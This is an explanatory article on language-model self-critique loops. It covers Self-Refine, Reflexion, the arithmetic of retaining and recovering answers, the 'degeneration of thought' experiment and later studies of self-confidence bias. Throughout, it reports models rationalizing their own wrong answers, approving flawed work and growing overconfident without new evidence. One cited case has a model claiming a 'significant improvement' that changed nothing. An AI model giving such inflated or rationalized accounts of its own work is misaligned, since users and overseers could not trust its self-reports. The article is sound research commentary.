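# Self-critique as rationalization and degeneration of thought in language models

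## How a model reviews its own work, and what can go wrong

A language model, such as ChatGPT, is a program that has learned from a large amount of text how to continue whatever text it receives. In self-critique, the model writes an answer, reviews it, and uses the review to revise it. This is attractive because it takes only a few more calls to the same model, with no new training and no person to check the work. Self-critique sometimes corrects mistakes, but at other times the review supports the mistake, and further rounds make the model more confident without making it more accurate. In 2023, researchers used the term "degeneration of thought" for a model's inability to produce new ideas through self-reflection once it is confident in an answer, even a wrong one.

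### The loop

Given a task x, the model M writes a draft, y1 = M(x). It then reads x and y1, with an instruction to look for faults, and writes a critique, c = M(x, y1). Finally, it reads x, y1 and c and writes a revision, y2 = M(x, y1, c). For a second round, y2 takes the place of y1.

In this invented example of a full loop, the task x is "A train leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 11:15. How long is the journey?" The draft y1 reads, "From 9:40 to 10:40 is one hour. From 10:40 to 11:15 is 45 minutes. The journey takes 1 hour 45 minutes." The critique c reads, "The first step is right, but the second is wrong because 10:40 to 11:00 is 20 minutes and 11:00 to 11:15 is 15, which makes 35." The revision y2 reads, "The journey takes 1 hour 35 minutes."

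The quality of a revision depends heavily on the critique. The revision prompt in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) contains the question, the previous attempt and the critique, with an instruction to fix any errors identified in the critique and to "maintain the original logic" if there are none. If the model misses the errors in a wrong draft when it writes the critique, its revision is almost certain to be wrong too.

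"Reflection" is a broader term than "self-critique loop". It covers any step in which a model reviews its own output before continuing, whether it does so because of a prompt or because of its training.

### Self-Refine and Reflexion

Two methods from March 2023 gave the loop its standard form. They differ in whether the model gets an external signal (information from outside its own text, such as a test result, a tool's output or a person's correction).

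In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had one model draft an answer, give feedback on it and revise it, with a separate prompt for each step and at most four rounds. In one of their examples, the task is to write code that adds the numbers from 1 to N. The draft adds them one at a time. The model then criticizes this as slow, suggests the formula n(n+1)/2, and uses it in the revision. The model received no outside feedback except in one appendix test. Scores rose by about 20 points on average over seven tasks, most of them matters of style or coverage, such as making code more readable. On school arithmetic the gain was 0.2 points or less. In the appendix test, an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong, and GPT-3.5's gain on arithmetic went from zero to 4.8 points. The 20-point average should also be discounted somewhat, because weak drafts are easy to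 improve and a survey of such methods, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), marks Self-Refine's drafting prompts as weak.

In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), the model attempted each task repeatedly. After each attempt, an evaluator scored the result, the model wrote a short note on what went wrong, and the system added that note to the prompt for the next attempt. The score was usually based on an external signal. For questions, the program compared the answer with the known correct one. For code, the model wrote its own small tests and a computer ran them. Only one version of the system, used in a text-based household game, relied on the model's own verdict. Another version used a fixed rule for the same game, such as a limit on repeated actions.

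Shinn and colleagues also tried their method without test feedback. On 50 hard programming problems, the plain model solved 60%, the full method 68%, and reflection without tests 52%. The plain model differs from each of the other two by only four problems, so this is weak evidence on its own. It does agree with later studies, which found that models often cannot correct their reasoning without outside help. Kamoi and colleagues place the bottleneck in the feedback step. They also object to scoring against known answers, since a system in real use has no answer key.

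### What revision does to accuracy

A question can go through the loop in four ways. The model keeps a right answer, loses a right answer, fixes a wrong one or keeps a wrong one. (A switch from one wrong answer to another counts as a wrong answer kept.) Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, built their analysis on these four outcomes, and two rates describe them. The retention rate is the share of right first answers that survive revision. The recovery rate is the share of wrong first answers that revision puts right. The names are those of *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026); other papers use different ones for the same quantities. If a is the accuracy of the first answers, then

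new accuracy = a × retention + (1 − a) × recovery.

Suppose a = 0.60, retention = 0.95 and recovery = 0.10. The new accuracy is 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.57 + 0.04 = 0.61. Out of 100 questions:

| Outcome | First answer | Revised answer | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right kept | right | right | 57 |
| Right lost | right | wrong | 3 |
| Wrong fixed | wrong | right | 4 |
| Wrong kept | wrong | wrong | 36 |

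All that extra computation buys one question. The break-even condition follows directly. Revision gains (1 − a) × recovery and loses a × (1 − retention), so it pays only if

recovery > [a / (1 − a)] × (1 − retention).

With a = 0.60 the factor in square brackets is 1.5, and recovery has to exceed 0.075. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out that the factor rises steeply, to 3 at a first accuracy of 0.75 and 19 at 0.95. A model that starts at 0.95, with retention still at 0.95, would have to fix 95% of its wrong answers just to keep the same accuracy. Self-review is therefore riskier for strong models. Yang and colleagues observed this on GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems. Llama3-8B kept 91.7% of its right answers, fixed 44.9% of its wrong ones and improved from 71.0% to 78.1%. GPT-4 Turbo kept more of its right answers, 96.8%, but still fell from 93.6%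 to 92.1%.

Solving the same condition for a shows that revision stops helping once starting accuracy reaches recovery / (1 − retention + recovery), which is 0.10 / 0.15, or about 0.67, with the numbers above. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, show that accuracy also ends up at this value after many rounds, provided the two rates stay constant. With these rates, a model that starts at 0.60 rises through 0.61 and 0.62 towards 0.67, and one that starts at 0.90 falls towards the same value.

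A single before-and-after score hides all of this. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted the four outcomes for 29 models with openly available weights on three benchmarks. Accuracy fell after revision in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task. Among the transition counts Zhang singles out, the largest gain was 25.5 points, for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K. The model fixed 381 answers but lost 44, which were 19% of those it had originally got right. The gain looks suspicious because the model started at 17.4%, whereas the older Llama3-8B started at 71.0% on the same benchmark in tests by Yang and colleagues. Some of the improvement may come from a second chance to finish an answer or put it in the expected form, and Zhang's checks show that length limits and answer extraction affect the counts.

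### Failures that look alike

Thirty-six wrong answers remained in the example above, but we can't tell why from the count. In the train problem, the draft's "1 hour 45 minutes" could lead to another wrong answer in at least three ways.

The critique may defend the answer: "From 9:40 to 11:40 is two hours, and taking off a quarter of an hour confirms 1 hour 45 minutes," when the amount to take off is 25 minutes. The model may also miss the error and write, "Each step is correct." Or it may notice the error but be unable to fix it, writing "the second step looks wrong" and then giving another wrong answer, 1 hour 25 minutes. Accuracy figures count all three as answers that stayed wrong, but they need different remedies. Better error detection helps a model that misses the error, but not one that finds it and lacks the skill or facts to correct it. If the draft is steering the critique towards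 approval, the remedy is to change what the model sees when it reviews.

Early evidence shows that models often miss their own errors. Madaan and colleagues report that ChatGPT's feedback on its arithmetic solutions amounted to "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, although only about 75% of its initial answers were correct. If both figures cover the same problems, at least three quarters of its wrong solutions passed review. We can't tell from these figures alone whether the model overlooked those errors or argued for them.

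Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, measured how well older models detect their errors and, separately, how well they correct them. GPT-3.5 labelled 81.5% of its wrong solutions as wrong and corrected 26.8%. Claude 3 Haiku labelled only 10.1% as wrong but corrected 29.1%, which suggests that it often solved the problem again and happened to get the right answer. Li tested detection only on wrong solutions, so a model that called everything wrong would score 100%. GPT-3.5's 81.5% may therefore reflect a tendency to call solutions wrong as much as an ability to spot errors.

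After noticing an error, a model has to find where it is before fixing it. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work in which models could correct an error once an outside source gave them its exact location. It calls this unsurprising, since continuing from the last correct step takes the same skill as answering the question originally. Li found that location hints did harm overall when the model itself produced them, with GPT-3.5's correction rate dropping from 26.8% to 15.5%. A poor guess at the location may lead the model to revise the wrong part of its answer.

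Models do not always fix their errors, even with good feedback. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026), models received a verifier's feedback on each draft, and some of the failed runs kept returning to earlier outputs. Among runs still unsolved after four revisions, those with more repetition were less likely to succeed in the next four.

In all of these cases, the same model writes the draft and critiques it. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that if the misconception behind the draft also shapes the critique, revision may only rephrase the error. Han, Zhang and Yang (2026) raise the same concern in *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models*. They argue from theory, without new experiments, and add that internal reasoning can "rationalize and amplify an initial error".

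A model can also fail in the opposite way, by giving up a right answer when someone asks "are you sure?" or a prompt insists that there must be a mistake. Attempts to make a model less stubborn tend to cause this. When Yang and colleagues gave Llama3-8B a prompt that urged it to find errors, its average recovery (the share of wrong answers it corrected) over three benchmarks rose from 29.3% to 48.7%, while its retention (the share of right answers it kept) fell from 90.9% to 67.8%. A prompt that stressed confidence lowered recovery and raised retention. Zhang likewise found, on yes-or-no reading questions, that more forceful instructions to switch lost more right answers than they recovered. Evaluations of any remedy for stubbornness therefore have to report retention as well as recovery.

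### Confidence, entrenchment and rationalization

Researchers measure a model's confidence in two ways. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Token-probability confidence is the probability the model assigns to an answer. If an answer has two tokens, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, its probability is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Researchers often record the logarithm instead, as Zhang does when tracking how revision changes the probability of the correct answer. Stated confidence is what the model writes when asked how sure it is, usually a percentage. Li has the model choose high, medium or low instead.

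A model's stated confidence and its token probability need not agree. A stated "90%" is generated text, and habits of phrasing from training can influence it. Once a model has written out its reasoning and arrived at "so the total is 42", the token probability of "42" as the final answer is close to 1, however weak the reasoning was. Yang and colleagues use "Confidence Level" to mean the retention rate, which is different from both measures.

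An ordinary language model has no private memory of having settled on an answer. Its weights, the numbers that training fixed, do not change while the loop runs. Each call computes the next words from the weights and the context, which is the text in front of the model at that moment. A running system may store intermediate results to save time, but it could recompute them all from the same text. An earlier answer therefore affects a later one through the words in the context. Madaan and colleagues pasted earlier drafts and feedback into the prompt so that the model could take account of them, and the "memory" in Reflexion is also stored text. If the draft is deleted, no trace of the decision remains, and if someone else's answer replaces it under the label "your previous answer", the model has no separate record to check the label against.

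Even with an empty context, a model may well repeat a mistake, because it has the same weights that produced it. A wrong answer can persist because the model would give it on any attempt, or because having the earlier answer in context leads the model to keep it. Only the second is entrenchment, which means growing confidence in an earlier answer, or growing resistance to changing it, without new evidence for it.

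The condition about evidence matters, because someone who adds a column of figures twice and gets the same total has good reason to be more confident. A critique that works the problem out afresh can also supply some evidence, but one that restates the draft supplies none. Entrenchment is also hard to infer from accuracy. The recovery rate may fall from round to round because of entrenchment, or only because the wrong answers left after several rounds are mostly the hard ones. Yang and colleagues found that constant rates fitted their five-round data well, which counts against strong entrenchment in their set-up. However, their model saw only its latest answer, without the accumulated history that Self-Refine keeps.

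Rationalization means giving reasons for a conclusion that those reasons did not produce. The term describes how a text arose and does not imply a conscious motive or a wish to deceive. Even a sound argument can be a rationalization if the conclusion came first. Models can easily rationalize because they have no private memory. Suppose a procedure passes on the answer "1 hour 45 minutes" and drops the working. A model asked to explain that answer cannot consult the steps that led to it, so it has to compose new ones. These may happen to match the old steps, or they may be whatever makes the answer look right, and the text can read the same in both cases.

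## The degeneration-of-thought experiment

The term "degeneration of thought" comes from *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023). The paper first appeared in May 2023, and a longer version followed in November 2024 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. By its definition, a model that has "established confidence in its answers" becomes "unable to generate novel thoughts later through self-reflection", even when its first answer is wrong. The definition makes confidence a condition for the lack of new ideas.

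They also proposed a remedy, multi-agent debate, in which two copies of a model argue and a third acts as judge. Almost all their evidence for the failure comes from comparing self-reflection with debate, so its strength depends on how they set up that comparison.

### The two-circles problem

The main example is a geometry puzzle. Circle A has one third the radius of circle B. It rolls around the outside of B without slipping until it returns to its starting point. How many times does A turn?

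The correct answer is 4, although the intuitive answer is 3. If A has radius r, then B has radius 3r, and the centre of A moves along a circle with radius 3r + r = 4r and length 8πr. A rolling circle turns once for every 2πr that its centre travels, so A turns 8πr / 2πr = 4 times. The intuitive answer comes from dividing the length of B's edge by the length of A's, 6πr / 2πr = 3, which would be correct if A rolled along a straight track of length 6πr. The extra turn comes from going around B. If A slid around B with the same point always touching, it would still have turned once by the time it got back.

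People make this mistake too. In 1982 the SAT, a US college admissions test, included a question of this kind whose answer options were all wrong, and the examiners had to regrade the test.

GPT-3.5 divided one circumference by the other and answered 3. When it had to reflect on this answer, it listed three reasons for keeping it, which Liang and colleagues reproduce on their conference poster. The reasons it gave were that it clearly understood the problem, that it had applied the correct circumference formula to both circles, and that it had calculated the number of revolutions correctly. It then wrote that it was confident the answer was 3.

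The formula and the division are indeed correct, but the model wrongly assumed that the ratio of the circumferences answers the question. The only part of the review relevant to that assumption is the model's claim that it understood the problem, which it did not support with an argument. The review added nothing new, so it was no reason to be more confident in the answer.

In the debate on the same puzzle, the second debater replied that A turns three times around its own centre and once around B, for a total of four. The explanation is loose, but the total is correct, and the judge accepted the answer. In the first version of the study, GPT-4 also answered four without reflection or debate. GPT-3.5's difficulty may therefore have come as much from the geometry as from reflection.

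### Five forced rounds

Self-reflection usually stops when the model approves its own answer. To see what happens if it continues, Liang and colleagues forced the model through five rounds of either self-reflection or debate. They scored each round by hand against the one before, giving 1 for disagreement and 0 for agreement. The average disagreement at a given round is the share of runs that scored 1 in that round.

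A graph of the results shows low disagreement for self-reflection and much higher disagreement for debate. The paper concludes that the self-reflecting model sticks to its wrong answers. It does not state how many runs the averages cover or whether a second person checked the scores.

According to the first version, the graph covers only questions that GPT-3.5 had answered wrongly with chain of thought, a prompt that asks the model to reason step by step. This restriction makes sense because a model should stick to its right answers, but it also selects the questions on which the model is most likely to repeat its mistake even without seeing its earlier answer. Separating that from the effect of seeing the earlier answer would require a control in which the model answered the same questions afresh several times, which Liang and colleagues did not run. They also report a temperature of 0,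 at which the model always picks the most probable next token. Fresh attempts at the same prompt would then be almost identical, so we would expect low disagreement even if the earlier answer had no influence.

The comparison with debate is also flawed, because much of the disagreement in debate comes from the prompt. The score for self-reflection compares a model's position with its own previous position, while the score for debate compares the positions of two debaters. The second debater's prompt includes the sentence "You disagree with the affirmative side's points."

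Such an instruction can produce mistaken objections, as in the debate on another of their puzzles. Alice walks up a hill at 1 m/s and down at 3 m/s, and the task is to find her average speed. The first debater averaged the two speeds and got 2 m/s. The second objected that nobody could calculate the answer without knowing the distance, but the distance cancels out. For a hill of length d, Alice walks 2d in a time of d + d/3, which gives 1.5 m/s. The debate still reached 1.5 m/s, so even a mistaken objection can be useful if it makes the model start again.

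Liang and colleagues also varied the wording of the instruction. Telling both sides to disagree on every point raised disagreement to 0.988 but did not produce the best translations. In *Should we be going MAD?*, Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023) told the second debater to agree with the other a set percentage of the time, and first-round agreement rose and fell with that percentage. More disagreement improved accuracy on Liang and colleagues' puzzles but reduced it on two sets of medical questions. Smit and colleagues suggest that this is because the puzzles are counter-intuitive by design. Contradicting the first answer usually helps if that answer is usually wrong.

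Debate alone does not preserve disagreement. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) followed panels of model judges through several rounds of discussion. In one set of 298 cases, the panels were unanimous in 55.4% of cases before discussion and 95.3% after one round.

A fairer test would have told the self-reflecting model to disagree with its draft as well. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that it would then have disagreed more often, since their error-hunting prompt, described above, made a single model change many more of its answers, including right ones.

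### Scores on the puzzles

Liang and colleagues collected puzzles like these into a test called Counter-Intuitive Arithmetic Reasoning. The first version had 50 questions, and the published one had 200. In the table, self-consistency means sampling several answers and taking the most common one.

| Method | Accuracy, 50 questions | Accuracy, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 20.0% | 26.0% |
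| GPT-3.5 with self-reflection | 20.0% | 27.5% |
| GPT-3.5 with chain of thought | 24.0% | 28.0% |
| GPT-3.5 with self-consistency | 30.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-3.5 with debate | 36.0% | 37.0% |
| GPT-4 | 52.0% | 51.0% |

GPT-3.5 answered 52 of the 200 questions correctly without help and 55 with self-reflection. Reflection helped little, as the hypothesis predicts. But the net gain of three questions does not show that the model was stuck, because Liang and colleagues do not report how many wrong answers it corrected and how many right answers it changed to wrong ones.

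Debate got 74 of the 200 questions right, 19 more than self-reflection. This gap is less certain than it would be with 200 unrelated questions, because the researchers wrote some of them as variants of others, and a model that gets one trick question wrong will probably get its variants wrong too. Debate also generated about a third more text than self-reflection.

Liang and colleagues also ran five ordinary tests of arithmetic and symbolic reasoning. Self-reflection beat chain of thought on all of them, by between 0.3 and 2.1 points. These gains are very small for a method that used 1.83 times as much text as chain of thought on the puzzles, but they are not the decline that the word "degeneration" suggests.

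### Bias and diversity in translation

The other main task was translating Chinese sentences that mislead a word-by-word translator into English. In one, the verb literally means "eat up", but the sentence is about destroying an enemy division. GPT-3.5 translated it as "Eat up an enemy division", and self-reflection left that unchanged. After a debate, the translation was "Eliminate an enemy division".

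Liang and colleagues used two measures to compare the methods on this task. Bias is the percentage of translations that human annotators judged to go against common sense. It was 29.0 for self-reflection and 24.8 for debate. The other measure is

diversity = 100 − Self-BLEU(first translation, current translation).

Self-BLEU measures the overlap between two texts by counting the short word sequences they share, and identical texts score 100. Diversity was 19.3 for self-reflection and 49.7 for debate, which correspond to Self-BLEU scores of 80.7 and 50.3.

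In debate, the "current translation" is the second debater's, so the instruction to disagree inflates diversity as well as disagreement. The measure also counts new wording as diversity even when the idea is the same. For example, "Devour an enemy division" would raise the diversity score but be as wrong as "Eat up an enemy division". This may be why diversity was more than two and a half times as high with debate, while errors were only about a seventh lower.

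One result in the first version of the study does not fit the definition well. On 200 sentences with an ambiguous word, GPT-3.5 interpreted the word correctly in 62.5% of cases without help, 69.0% with self-reflection and 79.5% with debate. Self-reflection therefore corrected at least 13 of the model's initial misreadings, so the model was not "unable" to come up with anything new. The published version leaves out these percentages, but its human quality ratings for the same kind of sentence also rose after self-reflection, from 3.14 to 3.43 on a five-point scale.

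### Confidence and the proposed causes

Confidence is central to the definition, but Liang and colleagues never measured it, either by token probabilities or by stated percentages. A direct test would measure the model's confidence in each first answer and check whether it revises the confident ones less often. Without that test, other explanations fit the results equally well. For example, a model may repeat an answer it is unsure of because it can't find a better one. In the two-circles example, the model does call itself confident, but only at the end of its review, which is weak evidence of how confident it was at the start.

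They propose three causes. Biases learned in training may distort the model's view of its own work, the model may be rigid and resist change, and it may lack outside feedback. For these causes they cite two articles, one in philosophy on whether reflection leads to wise choices and one on reflection among interdisciplinary experts. Both are about people, so the proposed causes are analogies that still need testing on models.

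The translation results are meant to test the first two causes, with the error rate as a measure of bias and low diversity as a sign of rigidity. But these measures redescribe the failure without explaining it, since we already knew that the model gives wrong answers and rarely changes them. "Resistance to change" in particular is almost another name for degeneration of thought.

Debate cannot separate the causes either, because it adds a second speaker, an instruction to disagree, a judge and more text all at once. Liang and colleagues count the second debater as a source of external feedback, but in the default set-up all three participants are the same model, and the second debater has no test result or tool output that the first one lacks. If debate helps in this set-up, it uses knowledge already in the weights, which a different prompt to a single model might also have brought out.

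Liang and colleagues published self-reflection scores only for the March 2023 release of GPT-3.5, although their study also includes GPT-4 and two small Vicuna models. This is a narrow basis for their claim that degeneration of thought is "an inherent deficiency of LLMs".

### Has anyone repeated it?

No one appears to have directly replicated the disagreement measure on models from 2025 or 2026. The term "degeneration of thought" has spread, and its meaning has loosened. *MAR* (2025), which proposes a debate version of Reflexion, uses it for a model that "repeats the same flawed reasoning across retries". This usage drops the condition about confidence and would also cover a model that lacks the skill to solve the problem.

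The closest later study, *First Try Matters* (2025), examined eight reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. It extracted every candidate answer from the working and checked whether later ones differed from earlier ones. Most reflections reaffirmed an answer the model already had, in every model and on every set of mathematics problems. This resembles the low disagreement found in 2023, but the study also counts problems that the model got right the first time, where reaffirming is correct. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, so much of the reflection was on answers that needed little correction.

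*Illusions of reflection* (2025) compares how often models repeat their errors with how often they would do so by chance, which Liang and colleagues did not do. The researchers gave models an open-ended task, sorted the failures into types, and checked whether a model that had failed once failed in the same way after reflecting. To estimate how often repeats would occur by chance, they shuffled the failure types among attempts at the same task 10,000 times. Repeats were more common in the real data than in the shuffled data. This shows that errors persist through reflection, but not that reflection causes them to persist.

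Other results count against the strong claim that reflection cannot produce anything new. In *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026), researchers had a model answer a problem, continue from the word "Wait", and answer again. After each round, they sampled 20 answers to estimate the model's accuracy. On some problems, accuracy rose from below 0.05 to nearly 1.0 within a few rounds. On others, it fell or stayed the same. The rounds allowed up to 1,000 tokens of new reasoning, so the successes may be new attempts more than corrections of the old answer, but the model still found answers it had almost never given before.

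*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reverses Liang and colleagues' ranking. Over three rounds, accuracy rose steadily only when the models revised their answers alone. When copies of the same model debated without guidance, they conformed to each other more with every round. Together, these studies suggest that models often repeat their answers when they reflect, but that "unable" is too strong a word.

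### The Mirror Loop

In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) asked whether a model that repeatedly revises its own text without outside input keeps changing it or settles down. He predicted that the changes would shrink towards zero and that a single outside check would restart them.

The experiment tested three small models, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection tasks. Each model completed 48 sequences of ten rounds, for a total of 144 sequences. In every round, the model received its previous output and an instruction to improve or correct it without adding new information. Half the sequences used only this self-critique throughout. The other half included one "grounding" step at round three, such as a calculation or a factual check, and then returned to self-critique.

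The main measure was normalized edit distance. This counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the next, and scales the count by length, so that 0 means no change. In the sequences without grounding, it fell for all three models:

| Model | Change in rounds 1–2 | Change in rounds 6–7 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.172 | 0.071 | 58.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.143 | 0.023 | 84.3% |
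| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.265 | 0.167 | 36.8% |
| All three | 0.193 | 0.087 | 55.0% |

Two other measures, the share of new three-word sequences and the change in meaning as estimated by an embedding (a list of numbers that represents a text), fell to nearly zero by rounds six and seven. In the sequences with grounding, edit distance rose 28%, from 0.148 in round two to 0.190 in round four.

The decline is consistent, but the prompt may have caused much of it. DeVilling told the models not to add new information, then measured how much new material they added. He reports that they complied more than 98% of the time. The grounding step lifted this restriction and also gave the model new text, so more editing is unsurprising. To show that verification caused the increase, he would have needed a control in which the model received an equally long but irrelevant text.

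"Settled down" is also too strong for most of the sequences. DeVilling counted a sequence as having plateaued if its average change over three rounds was below 0.05, and only 9 of GPT-4o-mini's 24 ungrounded sequences met that criterion. Gemini was still changing its text by 0.167 per round in rounds six and seven.

It also matters what the model settles on, since a text that stops changing may be finished, and stopping is the best outcome if the answer is right. DeVilling anticipated this objection and reports that, without grounding, accuracy on arithmetic and code stayed level or fell slightly, and that the pattern remained when he looked only at cases with room for improvement. But he gives no accuracy figures, so readers cannot tell how many wrong answers persisted. He also does not report whether grounding made the answers more accurate, which would matter most to anyone who wanted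 to use it.

Edit distance is a poor guide to whether a revision changes the substance of an answer. In the train problem from the previous section, correcting "1 hour 45 minutes" to "1 hour 35 minutes" changes one character out of 17, a distance of about 0.06. Completely rewording the wrong answer would score far higher. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) reports a real case of extensive rewording with little effect. GPT-4o repeatedly rewrote its own instructions, and in a run of 101 rewrites it kept replacing adjectives and section labels. Consecutive versions typically shared only about half their vocabulary, and in one rewrite the model claimed a "significant improvement". The researchers found no measurable change in its behaviour, yet by DeVilling's main measure the model would look far from stuck.

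DeVilling writes that a model in a mirror loop sounds more confident as it repeats itself, but like Liang and colleagues, he did not measure confidence. He notes that he tested only small models, and that larger ones might escape the loop or take longer to enter it.

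## How seeing its own answer makes a model more confident

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured how confident models were, which neither the degeneration-of-thought experiment nor the Mirror Loop did. They asked a model the same question twice, and the second time they either left its first answer in the prompt or blanked it out. Comparing the two cases shows how seeing the answer affects the model's confidence.

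### The two-turn experiment

Most of the results come from Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model from Google. The questions had two options, such as "What is the latitude of Ban Pa Sak? a) 16.8 b) 25.3", and the model had to reply with only a letter. The researchers made the wrong option by raising or lowering the true latitude by 50%, which made the task hard enough that the model got about three quarters of the questions right.

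They calculated confidence from token probabilities. Just before it writes the letter, the model has a raw score for each option, x_a and x_b. Its confidence in b is

e^(x_b/T) / (e^(x_a/T) + e^(x_b/T)),

where T is a constant that the researchers chose to make confidence match accuracy as closely as possible on 40,000 other questions. For Gemma 3 12B, T was 3.3. If the score for b is 4.6 higher than the score for a, the unscaled probability of b (with T = 1) is 0.99, but the scaled confidence is only 0.80. Without the scaling, the model would look much surer than its record justifies.

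The second prompt repeated the question and the model's reply, which read "My answer is b" in the shown condition and "My answer is xx" in the hidden one. It then described an adviser, another language model trained on the same data, and gave its accuracy as between 50% and 100%, with a note that 50% was chance. The adviser agreed with the first answer, chose the other option, or gave no advice because "xx" replaced its answer too. Finally, the prompt said that the model could change its answer and asked for a final one. The researchers had invented the adviser, including its answers and its accuracy.

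The second prompt had 36 versions, which combined two displays (first answer shown or hidden), three kinds of advice and six levels of accuracy. Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 questions in each version. Unlike a human volunteer, the model could not remember a first answer that was hidden from it, so the researchers could repeat a question 36 times without one attempt influencing the next.

### What a visible answer changes

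The model's final answer differed from its first in 32.5% of cases when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was shown, averaged over all kinds of advice.

| Advice | Answer hidden | Answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 12% | 0% |
| Agrees with the first answer | near 0% | 0% |
| Disagrees with the first answer | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Average | 32.5% | 13.1% |

(The 12% is not a published figure but follows from the other numbers in its column.)

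The row without advice shows the effect most clearly, because its two columns differ only in whether the model could see its first answer. When the answer was hidden, a "change of mind" only means that the second answer differed from the first, since the model could not see what it had written. Some of these changes happened by chance, because the researchers sampled the model's answers according to their probabilities. The model never changed its answer when the first one was visible.

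Keeping the answer is harmless in itself, because a model loses nothing when it stops switching at random, but the increase in its confidence is harder to defend. When the answer was shown without advice, the model's confidence in its first answer was on average 0.21 higher than it should have been, compared with an error of 0.001 when the answer was hidden. Accuracy cannot have risen to match, because no answers changed. The model received no new evidence, so this is entrenchment as defined earlier.

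Kumaran and colleagues call the effect a choice-supportive bias, the psychological term for the tendency to favour an option because one has already chosen it. People with this bias may, for example, remember the option they picked as better than it was. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* adapted memory and evaluation tests of this bias for 19 models and also found that models can favour their initial choices.

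Degeneration of thought is defined as occurring after a model becomes confident in its answer. But in the two-turn experiment, the model kept answers it could see at every level of initial confidence, even when it had barely preferred them to the alternative. Its confidence rose after the answer appeared in the prompt, so confidence may be a result of committing to an answer as much as a cause.

Unlike in a self-critique loop, the model in this experiment wrote no critique or reasoning, so the experiment measures the effect of a bare letter in the prompt. A draft that includes reasoning could have a stronger effect, because it contains arguments for the answer, or a weaker one, because it gives the model something to find fault with. Kumaran and colleagues checked that the pattern was not limited to latitude questions. They fitted a statistical model of it to fact questions with four options,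 and the fitted model also predicted Gemma's confidence on a multiple-choice version of GSM8K. The answers in those tests were also only choices among options.

### Copying, or commitment to its own answer?

The model uses the question as well as the visible letter, which rules out the simplest explanation for the missing changes, that it copies the letter without reading the question again. Kumaran and colleagues tested this with a task that the model always got right, deciding which of two two-digit numbers is even, and replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model moved away from the planted wrong answer in 74.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% for its real, correct answer.

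This rules out blind copying, but only on a very easy task. A model may correct a planted error when the right answer is obvious but still rely on the visible letter when it is unsure, as it often was about latitudes.

Another possibility is that text in the prompt outweighs knowledge stored in the weights. The researchers invented cities with four-letter names and listed 400 of them with their latitudes in the prompt, so the model no longer needed stored knowledge of geography. The final answer still differed from the first less often when the first answer was shown (17.2% of cases) than when it was hidden (33.2%). Most of the bias remained, although the preprint is inconsistent about whether it shrank. The main text reports no significant difference from the original experiment, while a figure caption reports a significantly lower bias.

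The most informative control changed only the attribution of the first answer, which the prompt now said came from another language model of similar size and unknown accuracy. The bias disappeared, with the final answer differing from the first in 31.3% of cases when the first was hidden and 33.2% when it was shown, a difference small enough to be chance. If any visible answer acted as an anchor, this one should have too, so Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from the model's tendency to stay consistent with itself.

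"Itself" here means whatever the prompt identifies as the model's own. The model cannot check this label, so the effect must come from the label. The result is also an odd way to handle evidence. The model's own earlier letter adds no new information, because the same weights produced it from the same question. Another model's answer would normally be at least weak evidence, since two models are less likely to make the same mistake than one model is to repeat its own. Yet the model became more confident after seeing its own answer, while the other model's answer had no measurable effect on how often it switched. However, the prompt did say that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which is a fair reason to disregard its answer.

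Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and Von Der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six recent open-weight models on three benchmarks, using three measures of confidence. The models were up to 26% more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when the identical answer appeared as the user's. The researchers call this "ownership bias" and trace it partly to the chat template, the formatting that marks which parts of a conversation come from the user and which from the model. Presenting the model's answer as the user's reduced the overconfidence without retraining. The same bias could also make a model lenient when it grades its own work.

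### How far advice should move a model

Kumaran and colleagues judged whether a model reacts too much or too little to advice by comparing its reaction with Bayes' rule, which gives the correct new probability after a piece of evidence.

Suppose the model has a confidence of 0.80 in B, and an adviser with 70% accuracy says A. Out of 100 such questions, B is right in 80, and in 30% of those, or 24, the adviser wrongly says A. B is wrong in the other 20, and in 70% of those, or 14, the adviser rightly says A. The adviser therefore says A in 38 cases, and B is right in 24 of them:

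P(B is right | adviser says A) = (0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63.

Confidence in B should fall from 0.80 to about 0.63, and the model should keep its answer. If the adviser had said B instead, confidence should have risen to 0.56 / 0.62, or about 0.90. From this starting point, opposition should lower confidence by 0.17, while support should raise it by only 0.10. A model that loses more confidence from opposition than it gains from support is therefore not necessarily making a mistake, and the size of each change has to be compared with the Bayesian one.

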